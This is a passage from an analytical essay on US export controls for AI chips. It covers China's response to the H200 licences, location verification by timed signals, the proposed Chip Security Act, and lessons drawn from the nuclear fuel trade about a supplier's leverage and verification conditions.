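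The rule also limits remote access. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them, and BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

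Location verification cannot check this condition because it concerns who uses a chip. A chip rented to a Chinese company may be in the location its export licence requires.

### The H200 licences and China's response

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A Commerce Department rule the following month allowed case-by-case licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 met these limits, but the B200 did not.

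The licences also capped exports of each chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers, and required the seller to certify that the exports would not cause shortages in the United States. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before shipment, and because they passed through the country, the government could collect its 25% as a tariff. Chinese buyers had to show that they would keep unauthorised users out. Most of these terms protected American customers or raised money, and they did not set up a system for tracking the chips after delivery.

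China already suspected that American chips might contain hidden controls. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or remote "kill switches" and should not have them. In September the regulator reportedly told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for their market. By November the government was reportedly barring foreign AI chips from data centres that received state money.

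Chinese officials treated some American chips differently from others. In January 2026 customs officers were reportedly turning away the H200, but by the end of the month Beijing had reportedly given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval for about 400,000 of them. Nvidia told investors in February that it had not yet earned any revenue from its export licences for the H200 and did not know whether China would admit the chips.

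Both sides had approved the sales, but no lasting trade had developed by December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. That is equivalent to less than 4% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue of $68 billion in the quarter to January 2026.

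Fear of tracking is only one possible reason for China's refusals. The government also wants customers for Huawei and other domestic designers, and a security objection is a convenient way to direct orders to them. Fear of tracking alone would not easily explain why officials approved some H200s and not others, since the hardware was the same.

Chinese companies have wanted the chips much more than their government has. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes Chinese AI companies trying to rent Nvidia computing power abroad before Washington tightened the rules. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with its chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen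 Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had not acknowledged this before. Buyers would hardly pay smugglers or rent machines overseas if they could get enough adequate Chinese chips.

### What Gulf and Asian buyers agreed to

The Gulf states accepted American conditions more readily. G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, began removing Chinese hardware under American pressure in 2023, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

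In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave the first direct approvals, allowing G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was only 7% of the yearly figure reported in May. American companies such as Microsoft received separate licences for their own data centres in the Emirates.

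Malaysia took on some of the enforcement itself. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit for the export or transit of American AI chips, with 30 days' notice to the authorities. Despite this cooperation, Washington ended Malaysia's exemption in November 2026 by adding it to the list of countries that need American licences.

These governments accepted security rules, reports and limits on resale. Their agreements are weaker evidence of how they would react to a device or program that regularly reported each chip's position to someone in the United States. The Chip Security Act would test their reaction.

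### How a timed signal can locate a chip

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening export enforcement. The best-known method is to time a message between a chip and a server at a known location.

The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old answer and replay it, and because of the key, no other computer can answer in the chip's place. The server measures the total time T. If the chip needs at least a time t₀ to produce its answer, the distance d between them satisfies

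d ≤ c(T − t₀)/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two is there because the message has to go out and come back.

Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets an answer after 8 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 1,200 km, even if it took no time to reply. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. A round trip to Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light, and about 20 through optical fibre, which carries signals at roughly two-thirds of that speed.

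The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying an answer, but not nearer. Relaying the message through another computer does not help, because the detour adds time. Answers to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Someone who extracted the secret key could still cheat by having an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

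A fast answer is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one is weak evidence of smuggling, because a congested network or a distant server also delays the answer. A chip that never answers might be in China, in a warehouse or switched off. In either case, someone would still have to check in person.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait. Small uncertainties in the network matter because a round trip over 20 miles of optical fibre takes only about a third of a millisecond.

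### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 calls for a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination, but only as far as is practicable with existing techniques. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or physical, so the Act does not necessarily require timed signals.

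Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists data-centre inspections, company statements and timed signals among the options for tracking chips. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement. Buyers could therefore face anything from paperwork to regular electronic checks of every chip.

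The committee's text also applies to covered chips sent to any foreign country. It is wider than the licence rules of November 2026 because it would also cover allies that can buy without a licence.

The blogger Laiba Rehman criticised the inspection option in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) because the act's text calls for "periodic" audits. These need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner might have time to move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound for inspections. It applies less to timed signals because a server can send them at any moment.

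In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, argued that tracking might not work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could implement the requirements. According to Newsroom America, he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

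Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account, although he wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. In December 2025 the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, as Newsroom America also reports. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

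Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of each chip, and that the records feed into BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells each year, and Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show how well the tool would work against an owner trying to deceive it.

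### Why the bill is closer to becoming law

Congress was considering the bill before the allegations about Nvidia. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other measures to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China protested (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In late October White House officials sent comments on the export measures to congressional staff, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

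The spying allegations made Congress much more likely to tighten China's access to chips. In November Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies. The businesswoman had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported that by then lawmakers and campaigners were saying Congress was more likely to act. Reuters reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a developing consensus.

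Nvidia also changed its position. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar chip measure from the defence bill. By the end of November 2026 it wanted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that his was the last approval that the three bills needed to go into the defence package:

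- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

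As of 4 December 2026 none of this was law. The negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers and the President still had to approve it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the defence bill because he wanted its military spending. Scott gave his approval on the day that interview appeared, so the odds have probably improved since.

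### How large the advantage is for three kinds of buyer

The United States has a large lead over China in AI chips, but the chips it offers China have only a small one. A B200 has about three times the processing performance of Huawei's 910C, but the United States won't sell it to China and so cannot attach conditions to its sale. The H200, which the United States has been willing to license, has only about a third more processing performance than the 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth.

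Chinese companies would still gain a lot from the H200, because Huawei cannot make enough chips and many programmers are used to Nvidia's software. But the Chinese government decides what they may import, and it gives more weight to self-sufficiency. Adding a tracking requirement to the existing terms would give it another reason to refuse the chips. Washington probably has more influence over Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, since it can put conditions on the data centres.

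An ally such as Germany or Japan has no comparable alternative. Europe and Japan do not make competing AI chips on a large scale, and an ally that chose Huawei would get weaker chips in uncertain quantities and end up in a dispute with Washington. The United States could therefore ask a lot of these buyers, but so far it has asked much less of them than of Malaysia or the Gulf states.

Some allies also have leverage. The United States needs Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, both to make its chips and to keep China from catching up. If the MATCH Act passes, the United States will be asking some of these allies to give up sales to China while their companies accept tracking of American chips. ASML, the Dutch machine maker, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

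The US advantage in supplying a third country that both the United States and China are courting depends on how much computing power that country wants. At three Huawei 910Cs per Blackwell chip, G42 would need about 105,000 910Cs to match the 35,000 Blackwells that Washington approved in 2025. That is about an eighth of the AI cards Huawei shipped in China that year, by IDC's count, and Chinese customers want those chips too. No supplier outside the American system is likely to be able to supply a project of this size soon.

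A country that wants only a modest national system could turn to China. The 3,000 chips in Malaysia's withdrawn announcement would have been less than 0.4% of Huawei's 2025 shipments, and China could supply that many for political reasons even while it is short of chips at home. Huawei's chips would be slower and harder to program than Nvidia's, but they might be good enough for a government that mainly wants to run existing models and strongly dislikes being tracked.

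## How far the uranium record applies to chip verification

Many people who want verification attached to American chips cite the nuclear precedent. They reason that a dominant supplier can make verification a condition of sale but loses that power as rivals grow, so it should set its conditions early and persuade other suppliers to adopt them. Most writers on the subject argue for only one or two steps of this argument.

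### The argument from precedent

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, argues that the United States and its allies have the power to set conditions. He writes that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. He proposes that states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and deny chips and cloud computing to states that stay outside the arrangement. He writes that the ability to exclude states would hold the arrangement together, much as control of highly enriched uranium does for atomic energy.

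Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import large quantities of the best chips only if an international agency had found that the country met agreed safeguards. He thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have only one to three. But this compares chips with today's nuclear market, whereas in 1955 enriched uranium had a single Western seller.

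Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the concentration of chip manufacturing won't last, which sets a deadline for chip verification. Some of the more ambitious controls, such as a meter inside the chip that counts its computations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. By comparison, planners in the mid-1970s expected the American share of enrichment capacity available outside the Soviet bloc to fall from 97% to 63% in six years.

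Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a reason to start before the tools are ready: the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and inspections to prevent the spread of weapons began with research reactors. He recommends building an incomplete system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they wanted to. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, supports the case for sharing conditions, and had argued in 2023 that cooperation with other countries was vital to controlling chips.

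The uranium record supports some of these steps better than others. American leverage did shrink, and a proposed nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia suggests how far. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the agreement includes a path to Saudi enrichment of up to 20%, possibly with American technology. The Saudis have also refused the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. In the 1950s Washington sold research fuel enriched to that level but kept the enrichment technology secret. Washington may have other reasons to be generous to Saudi Arabia, as it had with Euratom, so competition probably explains only part of the change.

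The advice to set strict conditions early has less support, because the United States never tried it. The conditions most buyers accepted in the 1950s were light.

### Objections to the comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no AI input is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and that AI's military value rises gradually, whereas a first bomb changes a country's position at once. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers already get chips, and export controls give Chinese companies a reason to make their own.

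The uranium monopoly was less secure than the argument about withholding inputs implies. Natural uranium was in surplus by 1959, so it is a mistake to treat enriched uranium as a scarce mineral, as that argument does. Enrichment was scarce, partly because the United States had stopped Britain from sharing it. The Soviet Union, Urenco and Eurodif were all selling enrichment within 25 years of the first American agreements. In both the uranium and chip cases, the lead is temporary and gives rivals a reason to catch up.

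The argument that chips gain value gradually with quantity is stronger. A country with a tenth of a leading company's chips can still run useful AI, whereas a tenth of the material for a bomb is not enough to make one. An inferior alternative is therefore worth more to a buyer of chips than to a buyer of uranium, so an American chip seller can demand less.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many use the comparison as a source of warnings or vocabulary, which does not require the technologies to be very similar. One warning comes from Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI plan that locks in one country's lead.

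In a series of posts about Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author add that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Inspectors of reactor fuel could learn most of what they needed by measuring quantities and enrichment levels. But the same chips can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next without moving, so a location check would not detect the change. O'Keefe concedes that chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Those uses make buyers want chips more, but they also make it harder to write a condition that forbids only dangerous uses.

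### A delivered chip keeps working

A reactor uses up its fuel, so an enricher can threaten to withhold supply at every reload, but a chip needs nothing more from its maker to keep running. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that for chip designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017, the median time from release to last known use in training one of the ten largest models of the day was 3.9 years. A buyer could therefore agree to conditions and ignore them once the chips arrive. Just Security raises this possibility for the Gulf states, which it says could freeze their payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

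Growth restores some of the seller's power. If a buyer needs g times as much computing each year, the chips it owns today will cover this share of its need after t years:

share covered = g^(−t)

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A buyer whose needs grow at that rate could meet 40% of them from its existing chips after one year and 16% after two. The table shows how these shares change with g. The figure for OpenAI is Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025, and the slow-growth case is invented.

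| Buyer | g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministry running a fixed service | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slow-growing company | 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| Buyer growing with the market | 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 4.0 | 25% | 6% | 2% |

Software improvements that let old chips do more probably don't weaken this result much. Software was already improving while buyers were increasing their purchases 2.5-fold a year, so the measured growth accounts for it. Raw computing power may even understate how fast old chips fall behind. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A buyer whose need for agents also grew 4.6-fold would meet only 22% of it from its old chips after a year.

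Belfield's claim that chips are hard to stockpile holds at least for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but it is wrong for a government that wants to run a fixed service, because that government hardly needs the seller once it has its chips.

A chip cut-off would also affect the buyer differently from a fuel cut-off. A reactor with two years of fuel in reserve runs at full power for two years and then stops. A company that loses its chip supply starts to fall behind within months, but its existing systems keep running, so the seller can do little more than stop its growth.

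The growth may not last. Epoch AI puts the rate at roughly sixfold in 2023 and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. The United States closed its enrichment order book in 1974, fearing a shortage that never came. A chip supplier that counts on buyers' future needs could overestimate them in the same way.

Engineers could in principle make chips depend on continuing supply, as reactors depend on fuel. Belfield describes a small processor on the chip that would periodically need a new signed certificate, without which the chip would slow down or stop. Withholding certificates would put pressure on a buyer faster than any fuel embargo. It would also greatly increase what Neff and Jacoby called sovereign risk, since the buyer's whole AI industry would depend on a foreign government's willingness to renew them. Ansari counts enforcement built into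 the hardware among the least mature of the proposed controls.

### Substitutes, smuggling and rented computing

A light-water reactor cannot run without enriched uranium, however much natural uranium its owner has, but a data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as Huawei already does, if it can get enough. So far that has been difficult on the largest scale. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

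Chip buyers also keep their alternative for longer than reactor buyers do. In the earlier example, building a light-water reactor ruled out natural uranium and raised the burden a country would accept from 30 to 80. A buyer of Nvidia chips can still switch to Huawei's next year. Rewriting the software would be a nuisance, but much cheaper than replacing a reactor.

Smuggling was a minor problem in the reactor fuel trade. A yearly reload for a large reactor weighs about 27 tonnes and is useful only in a plant that everyone can see. Chips are small, valuable and useful almost anywhere. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, thinks its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low because it covers only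 six months of government records.

Visits are not conclusive either. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and put dummies with copied labels and serial numbers in their place. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest, among other remedies, asking owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which would presumably expose a dummy.

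Smuggling weakens American leverage over Chinese buyers by giving them American chips without conditions. It also means that Washington asks countries such as Malaysia to accept checks mainly because of what other people might do there, whereas the uranium buyers of 1955 accepted inspection of their own conduct.

Remote use of chips has no parallel in the fuel trade. The OECD monitoring page *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives full of training data from China to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that renting gets around location checks. Auditors would therefore have to examine how much computing each cloud company provides to each customer, which Avellar and Grunewald list as a new and fairly intrusive method.

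But renting also turns computing back into something the buyer uses up. Customers pay by the hour or month, and the provider can cut them off within a day, leaving them no reserve to draw on. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The United States may have more leverage over customers who rent from these companies than it ever had over buyers of uranium.

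### Conditions on buyers and a treaty with China

All of this concerns what a seller can ask of a buyer. Governments might also use chip verification to check compliance with a treaty in which the United States and China both agreed to limit some kinds of AI, but leverage over buyers would do little to bring about such a treaty.

The two uses need different kinds of trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a device for enforcing one country's export controls need not be trustworthy to anyone else. Buyers only have to tolerate it, and some may welcome it because it lets them prove they are complying with their licences. Leverage can produce cooperation from other governments. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and he had formed a task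 force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025).

In a treaty, China would itself be a supplier. The inequality still applies, but its terms change. U becomes what China would gain from limits on American AI minus what it would lose from limits on its own, and A becomes what it could expect without an agreement. Offering American chips adds little to U because Beijing is already turning many of them away.

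The better precedent for such a treaty is arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which bought its weapons from the other. According to Baker, they verified some agreements by satellite and later added declarations and on-site inspections, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones. The strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, but weaker ones have failed, most notably when IAEA inspectors focused on the sites governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones.

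*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that shared fear of advanced AI's risks could bring rivals to agree, as fear of nuclear risks did. But it warns that neither side could simply trust security features the other had built into chips. It instead proposes devices outside the chips that would intercept the data passing between them or measure the power the chips draw. Experts from both sides would examine these devices before they were installed. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could provide further evidence, and these need the least new technology.

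The devices are not ready, however. The UN board reports that expert estimates for hardware verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to complete impossibility. A treaty would also have to cover Huawei's chips, and a rule for tracking American chips provides no information about those. The United States would have to open its own data centres as well. In 1957 it dropped a proposal to let the IAEA into its civilian nuclear plants, and it reversed that decision about three years later.

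Avellar and Grunewald hope that export verification will serve as a trial for international agreements. Their hope is reasonable, because the IAEA gained much of its early experience at reactors that ran on American fuel. But the trial would mostly test the method against traders and companies, while a treaty would have to withstand a determined state. China might also distrust a method that it first encountered as an American enforcement tool. Its internet regulator has already treated chip tracking as a possible backdoor.

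### Demanding more while ahead

Three policies follow from different readings of the uranium record. The leverage inequality, under which a seller can ask for at most U − A, helps to compare them. The first policy would use as much of that margin as possible now.

The best argument from the uranium record is that inspection conditions can last after the supplier loses the power that secured them. India kept Tarapur under inspection after American fuel stopped, and the Dutch and Germans let inspectors into their own enrichment plants. Another argument is specific to chips. Designers have to put any new security feature into a chip before it is sold, so a government that waits until it needs the feature will find millions of chips in use without it.

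However, the conditions that outlasted the monopoly were ones that buyers could easily accept. When Congress demanded much more in 1978, Euratom refused and went on reprocessing. Supporters of strict terms can fairly reply that Congress asked too late, when other enrichers were already selling. Nobody knows what Euratom would have accepted in 1960. But even in the 1950s, buyers expected heavy terms, and some had started looking for alternatives. Suppose the American offer is worth 100 to a buyer and the alternative 70, and Washington's conditions reduce the value of its offer by 25. The buyer still accepts, because 75 is more than 70. If a rival later offers something worth 95 with no conditions, the buyer will choose the rival.

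Much depends on which measures the United States demands. Avellar and Grunewald rate both timed location checks and on-site inspections as highly effective, but only the inspections as invasive. These ratings are judgements, and nobody has tried timed checks against a skilled opponent on a large scale. If the ratings are roughly right, Washington could learn much more about where its chips are while asking buyers to give up little more. It should then ask early for timed checks and be much slower to ask for off-switches.

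### Light conditions and reliable supply

The second policy tries to keep the rival's offer weak by giving buyers little reason to want it. In the example, a burden of 4 leaves the American offer worth 96, just enough to beat the rival's 95. Cheap and plentiful American fuel helped to stop a joint European enrichment plant in the 1950s and to persuade Sweden to adopt light-water reactors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made a similar case for chips. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he told President Trump that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if it had none.

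France is a counterexample, since it wanted a bomb and built its own enrichment plant regardless of the price of American fuel. China wants its own chips for security as well as commercial reasons. Light conditions on chip sales are unlikely to change that, and they would give China more computing power in the meantime. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) also objects that, while chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. Light conditions therefore make more sense for Malaysia or Brazil than for China.

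A reliable supplier matters to buyers at least as much as light inspection. When the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974, it gave utilities a reason to sign with Eurodif that was unrelated to inspection. American chip rules have changed repeatedly since January 2025. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends that Washington publish the security and reporting requirements it imposed on the Gulf companies, so that others know what they would have to meet. This would take little effort, and buyers who know the terms have less reason to fear that they will be tightened later.

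In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress suggests giving buyers easier access to chips if they accept verification. His plan would have amended the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. In countries where he thought diversion likely, the limit would have dropped from 1,700 H100s a year to 200 unless the chips had certified security features, such as location checks. A buyer who wanted more than 200 could then decide whether the extra chips were worth the burden of being tracked.

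That is close to the bargain of March 1958, when research reactors could get more highly enriched fuel in return for fuller safeguards. The weakness is that a buyer content with 200 weaker or untracked chips gives up nothing. Burga also advises against relying on such features in China or Russia, where the state could help defeat them.

### Common terms among suppliers

Agreement among suppliers does the most to protect strict conditions. If the rival in the example also imposes a burden of 20, the value of its offer falls from 95 to 75, and the American burden of 25 becomes just bearable again. Britain and Canada helped make inspection hard to avoid in the 1950s, and suppliers acting under common rules later obtained more from India than the United States had with its monopoly. For chips, the United States has begun to organise partners through Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the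 AI supply chain. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* reports that Israel and Qatar joined it within 48 hours of each other in January 2026.

Partners will expect a say in return. The Netherlands used its veto in Urenco to hold up the terms of a sale to Brazil, and ASML gives the country strong bargaining power today. O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that restrain the most powerful members. An arrangement with such procedures will move more slowly than American law, and its rules may be weaker.

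The greater difficulty is that the rival seller is China, not these allies. The allies supply machines, memory and factories for American designs, so their cooperation makes Huawei's chips scarcer, but only China can put conditions on the chips that Huawei sells. The Soviet Union imposed safeguards on its uranium customers after it had helped China towards a bomb and regretted it, and after it had joined a treaty that required them. No treaty requires China to impose similar conditions on its chip customers. China might come to worry about what those customers do with the chips, as the Soviet Union did with uranium, but it has little reason to adopt American conditions while the United States is trying to keep it from making better chips.
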